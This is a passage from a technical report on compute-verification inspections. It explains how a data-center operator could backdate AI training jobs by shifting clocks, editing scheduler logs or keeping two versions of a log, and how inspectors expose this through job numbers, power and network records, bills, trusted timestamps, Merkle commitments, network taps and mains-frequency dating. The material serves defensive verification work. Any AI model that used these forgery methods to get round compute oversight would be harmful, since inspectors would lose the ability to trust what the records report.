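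Sharma and colleagues did not study deliberate tampering, but two of their observations suggest that inspectors should be cautious when using impossible intervals to detect it. In some longer runs, these intervals became rarer over time, probably because the servers' clocks drifted relative to one another. An hour of records with contradictions may therefore be followed by an hour without any. In early runs, automatic time synchronization sometimes left offsets of more than 600 milliseconds, so impossible intervals of that size can appear even when nobody has forged records.

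### Time anchors and time anomalies

Detecting that a clock was an hour slow all month takes a time anchor, which is a time from an outside clock recorded alongside the local one. Causal order can't reveal the error, because every event would still appear after its cause. Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Was the clock correct?*, tested time anchors on virtual machines running Windows. They set one machine's clock back by about three hours and then made a Google search. The browser history recorded the search at 13:10:52 local time, while the web address of the results contained an outside time of 16:05:55, so the clock was 2 hours and 55 minutes slow. On a machine with a correct clock, the two times were 21 seconds apart.

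Anchors can also mislead. When the researchers reloaded the results page on the machine with the correct clock, the browser reused the old web address and the outside time in it. The local time was 11:36:01 but the outside time was still 10:44:59, which made the correct clock look 51 minutes fast. An inspector therefore has to know that both timestamps refer to the same event. At a data center, a job that downloads data from an outside server might provide an anchor, if the job's log contains both the local time and the time in the server's reply.

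Most events have no anchor of their own, and Vanini and colleagues warn against relying on the nearest ones. Suppose anchors at 10:00 and 10:05 both show that a clock was right, and a file has a last-access time of 10:02. Someone may have set the clock back five hours that afternoon and opened the file at 15:02, giving it a false time that falls between the two good anchors.

To catch such cases, they recommend also searching for *time anomalies*, which are signs within the system that its clock did not advance in step with real time. They give three kinds:

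- A message may record the change directly. When they set another machine's clock back by almost four hours, Windows logged a change from 17:01:26 to 13:07:31.
- Records may be out of sequence. In that machine's browser history, records 116 and 117 had times of 16:55:25 and 16:55:34, but records 118 and 119 had times of 13:21:29 and 13:21:35.
- A regular event may come at the wrong interval. The machines were set to synchronize their clocks about every nine hours, so a much longer or shorter gap would need an explanation. The test sessions were too short to show this.

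In one test with a correct clock, the nearest anchors were 96 minutes before a file's creation and 71 minutes after it. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the clock had been right, though finding no anomalies made them somewhat more confident. They did not cover timestamps edited after the event. Such edits don't change the clock's history and have to be detected by other means.

### One backdated job

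In the earlier example, a training run starts at 00:20 UTC, just after a rule takes effect at midnight. The operator could instead backdate only that job, which is submitted to 512 chips at 00:18:10 on 3 March and ends at 05:30. Subtracting 30 minutes from the submission, start and end times in the scheduler's database moves the start to 23:50 on 2 March. The job still lasts five hours and ten minutes, and nothing within its own entry looks wrong.

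The job's number is the first problem for the forger. Slurm numbers jobs in the order in which it accepts them. If this is job 48,213, its neighbors might look like this:

| Job number | Recorded submission time |
|---|---|
| 48,212 | 3 March, 00:11:40 |
| 48,213 | 2 March, 23:48:10 |
| 48,214 | 3 March, 00:19:05 |

Job 48,213 appears to have been submitted more than 23 minutes before the job ahead of it. One clock supplied all three times, so a constant offset can't explain this. The inspector should first rule out a job array, a group of similar jobs submitted together, because Slurm may not number some of the array's jobs until they start.

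The forger has few good alternatives. If he leaves the submission time alone, the job appears to start 28 minutes before anyone submitted it. If he gives the job a lower number, he has to find an unused one, and he leaves a gap at 48,213. He also has to change the number wherever else it appears, such as in the default name of the job's output file.

The power readings conflict with both the recorded start and the recorded end of the job, but the evidence against the end is stronger. Rack units read every 30 seconds show power rising at about 00:20 and falling at about 05:30. The rise comes half an hour after the recorded start, far more than the 93.5 seconds that the earlier error bounds allow for the first computation and the meter together, but an unusually long set-up script could explain it. The fall is harder to explain because the job's 64 servers drew full power for half an hour after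 its recorded end, with no job assigned to them. Clean-up can take a while, but it does not normally keep 512 chips busy.

Network flow records should show the same pattern. Once the inspector has joined the pieces of each long flow, the records might show the servers reading training data from 00:20:40 to 05:29:50, almost half an hour past the recorded end. A fault in the clock that stamped the power readings can't explain the late traffic, because the switch has its own clock. The two sources are less independent if both clocks follow the same time server.

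If the operator rented the servers and returned them as soon as the job ended, the provider's hourly bill would also contradict the false times:

| Hour, UTC | Server-hours for the true times | Server-hours for the false times |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00 to 00:00 | 0 | 10.7 |
| 00:00 to 01:00 | 42.7 | 64 |
| 01:00 to 05:00 | 256 | 256 |
| 05:00 to 06:00 | 32 | 0 |
| Total | 330.7 | 330.7 |

The totals are identical, but the false times put 10.7 server-hours on 2 March, so the discrepancy would show up in a daily bill but not in a monthly one.

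To make the site's own records agree, the forger would have to raise about 60 readings from each rack unit before 00:20, lower about 60 after 05:00, change the flow records in the same way, and deal with the job numbers. He might manage this if he controlled every system on the site, but he still couldn't change the provider's copy of the bill.

### Other ways to change the times

#### A job stretched or shortened

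Shortening a job in the records leaves some of its power use unexplained. If a job ended at 14:40 and the operator records 14:10, the rack units will show half an hour of full power with no matching job. At 400 kilowatts, that is 200 kilowatt-hours.

Stretching is harder to detect if the operator does it to hide other work. Suppose a declared job took three hours, the operator recorded five hours and ten minutes, and the same chips spent the remaining time on an undeclared job. The power stays high until the recorded end, and the bill shows the right number of hours. The inspector has to look at what the declared job produced. The job's last saved copy of the model and the end of its training step in Slurm's records may both date from the end of the third hour. The power may also dip between the two jobs, and the network may show a second burst of data loading. As noted earlier, crediting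 only an efficient run would limit the operator's gain.

A change to the clock during a job can also make the job look longer or shorter than it was. *Retention Horizons of Volatile Stores in iOS and Android Extractions* (2026), a study of how long phones keep certain records, looked for clock changes by reading each log in line order and counting every backward step of more than an hour. An inspector could do the same with a scheduler's log before relying on its durations.

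#### A block of entries moved together

A careful forger may move the surrounding jobs as well, so that the order and spacing of the entries stay the same. The contradictions then appear at the edges of the shifted block. If the forger subtracts 30 minutes from all of Tuesday's entries, Tuesday's first job may overlap with Monday's last on the same machines. For the half hour before Wednesday's first job, the scheduler's log will list the chips as idle even though they drew power. The forger can avoid both problems by choosing a block with idle periods before and after it.

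Routine jobs can expose a block of shifted entries even if there is no gap or overlap at its edges. If the block was moved 30 minutes earlier, a backup that starts at 02:00 every night will appear to have started at 01:30 that night. A graph of the differences between the scheduler's timestamps and a power meter's will also jump by 1,800 seconds at the start of the block and return to its previous level at the end.

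#### An entry inserted late

An operator might invent a job to account for chip-hours that undeclared work used. If he adds it a month later, the record will normally get the next free number but an old date. Slurm's accounting database numbers its rows separately from the jobs, so the forger needs a plausible place in both sequences. A late insertion puts only one record out of place, whereas in the Windows test the clock had moved, so all the browser history records after number 117 had earlier times. An honest delay can also put a single record out of place, for example if the scheduler queued it during a database outage.

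A forger can insert a line anywhere in a plain text log, but its time has to fit the lines around it. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger note that a mismatch may be a sign of tampering. Editing the file also changes its metadata. *Breaking Time* (2025), a SANS Institute study, tested four ways to falsify file times on file systems that Linux uses, including changing the system clock. The simplest is a standard command called touch, which can reset the time of last modification. Linux file systems such as ext4 also store the time when the file's metadata last changed, which touch can't set to a chosen value. To falsify that time, the forger needs a more specialized tool or a false clock.

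Deleted entries can leave gaps in a sequence. In the Norwegian phone case described earlier, Sandvik reports that row numbers were missing from the database before the phone restarted. The investigators also found that the phone's clock had moved forward 24 hours the day before. The backward jump that had looked like an attempt to create an alibi had only undone that change.

#### A slow slew

An operator who wants the scheduler's clock to be half an hour slow by the day of a disputed run could give it a false time source that loses 500 ppm. The shift would take almost 42 days. The clock would never jump, so it wouldn't skip or repeat any values, and all events would stay in order. The hypothesis that the clock was always right would pass both of Willassen's tests if the inspector used only that clock's timestamps.

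Comparing the scheduler's clock with clocks that did not slow down exposes the shift. The scheduler's clock will fall a further 43 seconds behind an independent power meter's each day. A genuine synchronization log will show a drift correction far from the machine's usual value. Interval counts will also differ, because the scheduler's clock will advance by only 3,998 intervals of 15 minutes during the shift while the utility's meter records 4,000.

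#### A common shift

If the operator sets the site's time server back by 30 minutes and every machine follows it, the site's records will still agree with one another, except perhaps when the change begins and ends. If the clocks step back at 00:20, for example, every machine repeats the half hour from 23:50, and the site has two sets of power readings for that period. The operator can avoid this by making the change before the first record the inspector will see and keeping it until after the last. Very large shifts may also cause security-certificate errors. Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues cite research that found wrong clocks on users' computers to be a major cause of these errors in the Chrome browser. A server whose clock is days behind may likewise reject a new certificate as not yet valid and log the error.

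Otherwise, only outside records can expose a shift shared by all the clocks. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four Samsung phones with the clock correct, set back and set forward to see which records kept an outside time. Call logs, voice recordings and web browsing records mostly showed the false time. Some records from text messages, notes, messaging apps, email and cloud storage kept an outside server's time, which let the researchers detect the change and estimate its size. At a data center, the equivalents are the utility's readings, a cloud provider's bills and audit logs, and messages timestamped by customers or outside servers.

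The table below lists the alterations together. "May still agree" assumes that the forger changed nothing else.

| Alteration | Records that may still agree | Records that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| One job backdated | The job's duration, the monthly bill | Job numbers, power and traffic after the recorded end, the hourly bill |
| Job shortened | Start time, job numbers | Power, traffic and billed hours after the recorded end |
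| Job stretched over hidden work | Power, the bill | Times of the job's last output, step records, the expected length of an efficient run |
| Block moved together | Order, durations and spacing within the block | Jobs next to the block, routine jobs, power, traffic |
| Entry inserted late | Power, if hidden work ran at that time | Job and row numbers, older copies, file metadata |
| Slow slew | Order of events on the machine | A growing difference from other clocks, the synchronization log, the count of meter intervals |
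| Common shift | All records made on the site during the shift | Outside records, and any step at the start or end |

### WoSign's backdated certificates

The best-documented case of backdating to get around a deadline involves WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. From 1 January 2016, an industry rule banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an aging cryptographic method. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, but the issuing authority chose that date.

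*WoSign and StartCom*, a 2016 investigation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes 62 SHA-1 certificates with start dates on Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign had issued other certificates of this type almost entirely on working days. Their times fell within Chinese working hours, with a visible lunch break, which suggests that employees approved them by hand. The times on the 62 certificates were spread over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it very unlikely that employees had come in on a Sunday and worked around the clock.

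Six of the certificates contained stronger evidence: signed timestamps from the public logs of Certificate Transparency. A log has to create such a timestamp before the authority can add it to the certificate and sign it, so a certificate can't be older than the timestamp inside it. In these six, the timestamp was between 10 and 28 days later than the certificate's start date. WoSign had issued 898 certificates containing these timestamps in all. The gap was usually less than three hours, and apart from these six it never exceeded 51 hours.

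Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* gives the individual times. One certificate had a start date of 20 December and a log timestamp of 18 January. Another had a log timestamp of 5 January, 17 seconds before that of a correctly dated, newer-style certificate for the same website. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had probably issued the two together. But three of the six log timestamps were from 31 December, when SHA-1 certificates were still allowed, so the false start dates on those three certificates didn't help anyone avoid the ban.

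A 7 September draft of Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016) also cited the sequential numbers in WoSign's own certificate log as evidence of backdating. The certificates' start dates rose roughly in order until 31 December, followed by 64 certificates all dated 20 December. Mozilla later removed this argument from the page, so it deserves less weight than the signed timestamps.

WoSign disputed most of the findings. It accepted that the six certificates had false dates, but blamed a software fault. It described 47 of the others as normal orders, and said that customers with a second certificate had come back for it months later. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign first denied the allegations and later admitted backdating 64 certificates.

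A related case made WoSign's explanation less believable. StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought, issued an SHA-1 certificate to an Australian payments company. Its start date was also 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The certificate first appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after the customer's old one expired. Each of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they fit a certificate issued in mid-2016 much better than one issued in December 2015.

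Mozilla had to rely on the same kind of date for its penalty. Its final decision was to stop trusting WoSign and StartCom certificates with start dates after 21 October 2016. Either company could have evaded this by backdating again, so Mozilla threatened to remove both permanently if it found more cases. An inspector may face a similar problem when a rule depends on a date that the operator supplies.

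### How people tamper with records

WoSign seems to have put false dates in its certificates as it issued them. In *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering*, Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to change records afterward. They gave ten students a Windows computer on which someone had opened an email at 19:43 and downloaded pictures at 19:44. The students had two weeks to make the download appear to have come first. They had to work on the running computer, so their tampering could leave traces.

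All of the students kept one event fixed and moved the other. Most shifted every related time by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between them realistic. Their use of this block shift, described above, suggests that inspectors should expect it even from inexperienced forgers. They began with the email program's or browser's records, and only some went on to change deeper records in the operating system and file system.

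Some decided which event to move by thinking about what an investigator might find elsewhere. Three avoided changing the email, partly because a mail server or internet provider might have an unaltered copy. Others worried that the order of entries in a database would not match their new times. Some chose tools that would leave few traces of their work, and others repeatedly deleted traces and then the traces of the deletion. Two hardly tried to hide their traces, and one explanation was that it would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely".

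The study tested ten students with similar training on a single task, so it can't show how often tampering succeeds. An operator would have skilled administrators, more time and perhaps the ability to work on copies of the records instead of the running machines. But a data center also has many more linked records than one home computer.

A dispute over a Moscow anti-doping laboratory is closer to an inspection, because outside investigators had to examine the laboratory's own database. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the World Anti-Doping Agency obtained a copy of the database from a whistleblower in October 2017. In January 2019, its investigators entered the laboratory and made their own copy, which they could compare with the first.

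Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger describe how the examiners recovered old backups and looked for rows that someone had added, deleted or altered between versions. The examiners also searched for records out of sequence, and compared database times with file system times to detect backdating. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reported that the investigators found 25 deleted messages and the use of a command that made earlier deletions unrecoverable.

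The Russian anti-doping agency rejected the findings of manipulation as one-sided and insufficiently proven, and said it had never had access to the laboratory's data (RUSADA, 2021). Access matters in inspections too, because comparing two copies may prove that someone changed a record without showing who did it.

### Records invented together

All the internal tests work by detecting disagreement between records, so an operator who writes every record can pass them by making the records agree. To hide four weeks of undeclared work, for example, he could copy the genuine records of an earlier four-week period, add 28 days to every timestamp and renumber the jobs. The days of the week would still match. The delays, the noise in the power readings and the clock drift would look real because they came from real machines, so he wouldn't need to simulate them.

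If the operator did this carefully, every effect would follow its cause, every timestamp would be one the clock could have shown, and the scheduler, meter and switch records would fit on one timeline. Heinzl and Nissl warn that such agreement doesn't make the timestamps authentic. An inspector who had kept the earlier records might notice the repetition. Otherwise, the inspector would need a record the operator did not write, such as the utility's own reading for one of those days.

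## Trusted timestamps and other outside proofs of time

Outside parties can make records much harder to fabricate by fixing their contents and time as the operator produces them. A *trusted timestamp* is an outside party's statement, usually signed, that particular data existed by a particular time. A *commitment* is a cryptographic hash that the operator hands over now to fix the contents of data he will show later.

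A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who receives only the hash can't reconstruct the file from it, so an operator can commit to confidential logs without revealing them. But if a record has only a few possible values, the recipient could hash them all and see which matches. The operator should therefore add a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

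### How a timestamping service works

The usual procedure is RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It has four steps:

1. The operator's program hashes a log and sends the hash to the service, preferably with a random number.
2. The service checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the log.
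3. The service returns a signed token with the hash, the time in UTC, a serial number, the operator's random number and, optionally, the accuracy of the time.
4. The operator's program checks the signature and the hash. It also checks the random number, which shows that nobody has substituted an old reply.

If a token gives a time of 00:31:07 and an accuracy of one second, the service created it between 00:31:06 and 00:31:08. Heinzl and Nissl's rule for ordering two timestamps also applies to tokens, unless one service issued both and marks its tokens as always being in order.

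To check the log later, the inspector hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the token and verifies the signature with the service's public key. If everything matches, the log existed in exactly this form by 00:31:08. It may have been years old by then, and its entries may be false. An operator could write a false start time at 00:25, have the log stamped at 00:31 and receive a genuine token for it.

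In the European Union, a timestamping service can obtain "qualified" status under the 2014 eIDAS regulation. Article 41 gives a qualified timestamp a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since. All member states must recognize the timestamp, and anyone who disputes the time in court must provide evidence against it. Courts can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it may have to prove that it is reliable. The presumption doesn't cover whether a timestamped log's contents are true, and it would not bind inspectors under an international agreement unless the agreement adopted it.

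#### If the signing key leaks

Anyone who steals the service's signing key can create tokens with any past date. According to Adams and colleagues, nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, even the genuine ones. If the service kept a record of every token it issued, it may be able to identify the forgeries. An operator can also get tokens from two services, so that a forger would need both keys.

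Retiring a key is less serious. If the service revokes the key's certificate and gives an ordinary reason, such as replacement, earlier tokens remain valid, but they all become invalid if it gives no reason. Someone also has to stamp old tokens again before the key that signed them becomes too weak.

In an inspection, theft may be a smaller risk than a government ordering a timestamp service in its own country to sign false times. Tokens from services in two rival countries would protect against this better than two tokens from the same country.

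### Linked timestamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to stop even a dishonest service from issuing false times. Their main solution links each certificate to the one before it. Certificate number *n* contains

*(n, time, client, hash of the document, link)*,

and the link contains the time, client and document hash from certificate *n − 1*, plus a hash of that certificate's own link. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

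Suppose the operator's log was request 5,001 to the timestamping service, and a hospital made request 5,002. The hospital's certificate contains the hash of the operator's log. If the operator and the service later agree to replace the log with a false one, the new hash won't match the hospital's certificate. An inspector can ask the hospital for that certificate, then ask the next client for theirs, and so on. The operator and the service could hide the replacement only by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than the inspector was willing to check.

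Linking also prevents a service from postdating a document, because the certificate must contain hashes from the requests just before the claimed time. A document's position in the chain shows that it was stamped between the neighboring requests, so the method is most precise when requests are frequent.

Haber and Stornetta point out that these limits don't depend on signatures. A thief with the service's key could sign a false certificate but couldn't fit it into a chain whose later certificates other clients already hold. For the scheme to work, clients must keep their certificates. In a variant, each certificate links to several earlier ones, so losing one certificate doesn't break the chain.

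A service can avoid depending on its clients by publishing a hash that covers the chain so far. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in *The New York Times*. To change an old entry without detection, a forger would also have to replace every library's copy of the newspaper.

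The 1991 paper also describes a scheme without a central service. The hash of the document selects *k* other users at random, and all of them sign the time. If a fraction *p* of users are dishonest, a forger needs about *(1/p)^k* attempts to find a document whose hash selects only dishonest ones. With half the users dishonest and 40 signatures, that is about a trillion attempts, which a data center full of AI chips could probably make in minutes. With 80 signatures, the forger needs about 10^24 attempts. An agreement among a few governments could more simply require each government to sign.

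If someone breaks the hash function used in linked timestamps, all earlier timestamps come into doubt. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic payments, where transfers made before the break remain valid. They propose stamping the old certificates again with a new method while the old one is still secure, which preserves the original dates.

### Merkle trees and public logs

A data center produces too many records to timestamp one at a time. A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root, and lets the operator later prove that any one record was included.

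The following toy example uses three-digit hashes. The combined hash of two hashes *x* and *y* is the last three digits of 31*x* + 17*y*. A forger could easily defeat this rule, but the structure is the same as with SHA-256.

| Level | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 4 | Hash of each record | 214, 507, 388, 951 |
| Left pair | 31 × 214 + 17 × 507 = 15,253 | 253 |
| Right pair | 31 × 388 + 17 × 951 = 28,195 | 195 |
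| Root | 31 × 253 + 17 × 195 = 11,158 | 158 |

The operator gives the inspector only the root, 158. If the inspector later asks for record 3, the operator supplies the record and two other hashes, 951 and 253. The inspector hashes the record to get 388, combines it with 951 to get 195, and combines 253 with that to get 158. If the operator had changed the record so that its hash was 389, the result would have been 685.

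Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a month of records like Trieste's, with 24 billion rows, the operator would have to supply 35 hashes, or about 1,100 bytes with SHA-256.

Public logs use the same structure to show that nobody has removed or altered old entries. Suppose the log above grows to eight records and the four new ones combine to 640. The new root is the last three digits of 31 × 158 + 17 × 640 = 15,778, or 778. The log's operator can prove the old entries are unchanged by supplying 640. Anyone who kept the old root, 158, can then combine the two numbers and check that the result is 778. The Certificate Transparency logs that exposed WoSign's six false dates work this way.

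These proofs can't reveal that a log's operator is showing different versions of the log to different people. To detect this, users have to compare the roots they have received. If two inspectors hold different roots for the same log at the same size, the operator has cheated or made a serious mistake.

### Latest and earliest possible times

A timestamp shows only that the data existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta therefore describe timestamping in general as evidence that a document "has not been back-dated". An operator may also want to make a record look newer than it is, for example by presenting last month's power trace as this month's. To rule this out, the inspector needs evidence of the earliest time the record could have been created.

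An unpredictable public value can show that a file was completed after a certain time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a *randomness beacon* to publish 512 random bits every minute. If a log file contains the beacon's value from 00:30, the operator must have completed the file after 00:30, because nobody could have known the value earlier. If a timestamping service then stamps the file at 00:31:07, with an accuracy of one second, the operator must have completed it between 00:30:00 and 00:31:08.

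However, these limits apply to the file as a whole. An operator could paste a fresh beacon value below a month-old power trace, and the file would pass. To set an earliest time for the contents, the value has to affect them in a way the operator can't easily undo. For example, the rules could require a training job to use a beacon value to decide the order in which it processes its data. The operator could not have computed the resulting model before the beacon published that value, and an inspector could check that the job used the value by rerunning part of it.

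Haber and Stornetta suggest a similar approach for telephone calls. If a switch had to include information from the previous call before connecting the next one, each call would have an earliest and a latest time. A scheduler could also require a new outside value before starting each job, but an operator who controlled the scheduler could still write a false entry for a job that never ran.

### An operator with several versions of a log

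Genuine timestamps don't prevent an operator from preparing two versions of a log. On 3 March, he could write one log in which the training run started at 00:20 and another in which it started at 23:50 the night before. He could get both timestamped that morning and wait to see which one he needed. If an inspector asked in June, he could show the false log with a genuine timestamp from March.

The inspector couldn't tell from the token that another version existed. Under RFC 3161, a service must not include the requester's identity in a token. Serial numbers must be unique but needn't be consecutive, and other customers' tokens are numbered in the same series. The inspector therefore can't tell from the tokens how many tokens the operator obtained.

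To prevent an operator from keeping two versions of a log and choosing between them later, the inspector receives a single numbered series of commitments as the operator makes them. Each contains its number, the hash of the previous commitment and the Merkle root of all the records from one period. If number 1,440 is the only commitment for the hour after midnight, the operator has to choose one version before sending it. Adding the second version later would mean replacing a hash that the inspector already holds.

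The rules also have to specify what goes into each tree. Otherwise the operator could put both versions into the same tree as separate records and later reveal only the one he preferred. The Merkle proof would be correct, and the inspector would not see the other version. To prevent this, the rules can give every source a fixed place in the tree, with exactly one place for each hour's scheduler log, and require the operator to state the total number of records.

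Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could add a hash of every document to a daily log and stamp the log each evening. This costs less than stamping each document and also reveals whether anyone has destroyed one. They thought it would work best for documents that nobody has a reason to alter until much later, when it would be too late to tamper with them. Many scheduler entries are like this, but if a job starts 20 minutes after a deadline, someone may have a reason to alter its entry before the log is stamped that evening.

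### How long a record stays open to change

The operator can change a record until he hands over the commitment that covers it. If he makes a commitment every *T* and has up to *d* to deliver it, he can have as long as *T + d* to change a record. With hourly commitments and a five-minute delivery limit, that is 65 minutes.

The timing of the commitments matters as well as the interval. The table shows the false start times available for the run that began at 00:20 on 3 March, assuming immediate delivery:

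| Commitments | Earliest false start | Entry stays open until |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, at noon | 12:00 on 2 March | 12:00 on 3 March |
| Hourly, at half past | 23:30 on 2 March | 00:30 |
| Hourly, on the hour | 00:00 | 01:00 |
| Every ten minutes, at 00:05, 00:15 and so on | 00:15 | 00:25 |

Hourly commitments leave entries open to change for the same length of time whether they are made on the hour or at half past, but only those made on the hour protect a midnight deadline. With commitments at half past, an operator who starts a run at 00:20 has ten minutes to record the start as 23:50 instead. Commitments on the hour lose this protection if the delivery limit is too generous. If the midnight commitment could arrive as late as 00:30, the operator could still add the run to it at 00:20.

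These limits depend on each commitment covering every job that has started by then, so that a missing job can be taken as not yet started. Genuine records sometimes arrive late, for example when Slurm's accounting database is down. The operator should add such a record to the next commitment and mark it as late, rather than reopen the old one. The operator should also make corrections as new entries and leave the originals in place.

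An agreement could require commitments at short intervals without creating much data to send or store. One SHA-256 hash a minute adds up to about 46 kilobytes a day.

Even very short intervals between commitments can't prevent a lie that the operator has planned in advance. The operator could log a fictitious 512-chip job at 23:50 every night before a possible deadline, keep the entry if it was needed, and otherwise record that the job had failed. The commitments would be valid, but the power trace would show no rise at 23:50, so investigators still need to compare the records with each other.

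### Commitments timed by the people who receive them

An inspector can get stronger evidence by taking hashes directly from the network than by relying on the operator's logs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a system. Cankaya also worked on the traffic-fingerprinting device mentioned at the start of this report.

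In this design, small devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, hash it in blocks, and send out only the hashes. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the operator and the inspector, who both store them. The operator also keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. The inspector can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to enter the matching traffic into a sealed computer system, which checks it and releases only an agreed result. The operator fails the check if the traffic is missing or has the wrong hash.

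Both parties record when each hash arrives, using their own clocks. The taps don't attach timestamps to the hashes, because the last digits of a time could carry hidden information. A dishonest tap can't hide stolen data in the hashes themselves, because the operator can recalculate every hash from his own copy of the traffic. But if a tap reported times to the nanosecond and the operator could verify them only to the microsecond, the last three digits could hold about ten secret bits per hash. At 1,000 hashes a second, the tap could leak more than 100 megabytes a day.

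The timing of a tap's hashes could also carry a hidden message. To prevent this, the operator's equipment forwards the signal, possibly in batches or after random delays. A copy of the forwarded signal goes back to the inspector's device, which can check that the contents are unchanged.

This protection makes the times less precise. A hash that arrives at 00:20:40 shows that the traffic passed the tap by then. If the operator's equipment may hold a hash for up to ten seconds, the traffic could have passed as early as 00:20:30, so the inspector has to include those ten seconds in the error bound. An agreement would need to set a maximum delay. The operator could make traffic look later than it was by holding hashes longer, but could not make it look earlier.

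The operator might also drop some hashes before they reach the inspector. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign the roots of a growing Merkle tree, which would expose any gaps.

In this design, the operator can't submit multiple versions of the network traffic, because the taps hash whatever passes. But he may also describe the traffic with a list that matches ranges of hashes to jobs. If he can write this list months later, he can adapt it to the inspector's questions, so it would be safer to include it in the regular commitments.

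Cankaya presents the system as a proposal and asks experts to find its faults. Open questions include how much traffic each hash should cover and where the inspector's receiver should be. The design also assumes that guards and inspections will prevent servers from communicating by a route that bypasses the taps.

### Dating a trace by mains frequency

The frequency of the electricity supply is a natural source of unpredictable public values. It is nominally 50 or 60 cycles a second, but it rises slightly when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. The variations are almost the same at sites on the same grid. In *Natural Timestamping Using Powerline Electromagnetic Radiation*, Li, Tan and Yau compared two places 12 kilometers apart in one city. The frequency varied by less than 0.1 hertz over an hour, and the two sets of readings differed by 0.0001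 hertz on average.

To date a trace, the inspector slides its frequency readings along a reference recording with reliable UTC times. At each position, a program adds up the squared differences between the trace and the reference, and the position with the smallest sum gives the time of the trace. If the operator has set every clock on the site back by 30 minutes, frequency readings labeled 23:50 will match the reference at 00:20. The method can expose a shift shared by all the site's clocks because it doesn't rely on any of them, provided that the reference comes from the grid operator or from the inspector's own recorder elsewhere on the grid.

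Three groups have measured how long a trace has to be and how accurately it can be dated:

| Test | Length of trace | Length of reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan: same floor | 8 seconds | 10 minutes | Exact cycle every time |
| Viswanathan: different floors | 64 seconds | 10 minutes | Exact cycle every time |
| Viswanathan: 9 to 12 km apart | 6.7 minutes | 10 minutes | Exact cycle every time |
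| Li: sensor with a special antenna | 5 minutes | 1 hour | Median error of 37 to 82 ms |
| Li: sensor with a plain wire | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Median error of 142 to 220 ms |
| Hua: very noisy signal | 8 minutes | 5.6 days | Within 10 seconds every time |
| Hua: very noisy signal | 32 minutes | 23 days | Within 10 seconds every time |

In *Exploiting Electrical Grid for Accurate and Secure Clock Synchronization*, Viswanathan, Tan and Yau (2018) measured the length of every mains cycle at wall sockets in Singapore. They could synchronize two clocks 10 kilometers apart with an average error of 0.1 milliseconds. But their test matched a 6.7-minute trace to a ten-minute reference, which leaves only 200 seconds of possible positions, so it doesn't show that a trace of that length could be placed within a whole day's recording.

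Li and colleagues recorded the weak radiation from power lines using sensors with no connection to the mains. The sites were up to 24 kilometers from the reference recorder. Even with a plain wire as the antenna, 95% of timing errors were below 0.8 seconds.

*Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* by Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) covers longer searches, using recordings from central China. They added noise about 300 times as powerful as the mains signal, to imitate a faint hum in a sound recording. At that noise level, one-minute traces matched correctly only half the time, even when the search covered a single hour. Five-minute traces matched correctly about 90% of the time. A meter wired to the supply should have much less noise. But Hua and colleagues cut their test traces from the reference itself, so the tests left out faults in recording equipment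 and clocks.

Electrical conditions at the site can also affect the match. Large buildings receive power in three phases, whose voltages rise and fall at different moments. When Viswanathan and colleagues compared sockets on different phases of the same floor, a two-minute trace identified the exact cycle only 25% to 66% of the time. The inspector should therefore record the same phase at both places. Heavy industrial equipment near one of the recorders increased the error, though it stayed below a second. Reference tests at an AI data center, which is also a heavy load, would show how large this effect is there.

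#### Whether data-center meters record enough

Most power readings can't be dated this way because they give watts, not the frequency of the supply. A chip's power sensor can't be used either, because the server's power supply has already converted the mains to direct current. The inspector needs a meter that saves frequency readings or the electrical waveform.

Hua and colleagues recommend reading the frequency every one to five seconds. With five-minute traces and somewhat less noise, readings 20 seconds apart reduced the success rate by less than five percentage points. The Trieste site polls its rack units and facility meters every 30 seconds, which is slower than any rate Hua and colleagues tested, though a long trace might compensate. A utility's 15-minute energy totals are useless for this purpose.

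The readings also need enough decimal places. The frequency usually moves by less than 0.1 hertz, so a rack unit that rounds to the nearest tenth would show almost no variation. Power-quality analyzers, which some large sites have on their incoming supply, are more promising. The strictest class in IEC 61000-4-30, the international standard for these instruments, requires a frequency reading every ten seconds, accurate to 0.01 hertz. That might be enough to find a half-hour shift, but the inspector should first test the method on traces with known times.

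A recorder owned by the inspector would be more reliable and needn't cost much. Viswanathan and colleagues built theirs from a microcontroller, a small circuit and a cheap single-board computer (a Raspberry Pi). A recorder that stores two bytes per cycle would produce less than nine megabytes a day. The recorder should be on the grid side of any backup power system that generates its own waveform. A site that runs entirely on its own generators has its own frequency, so there is no outside reference to compare it with.

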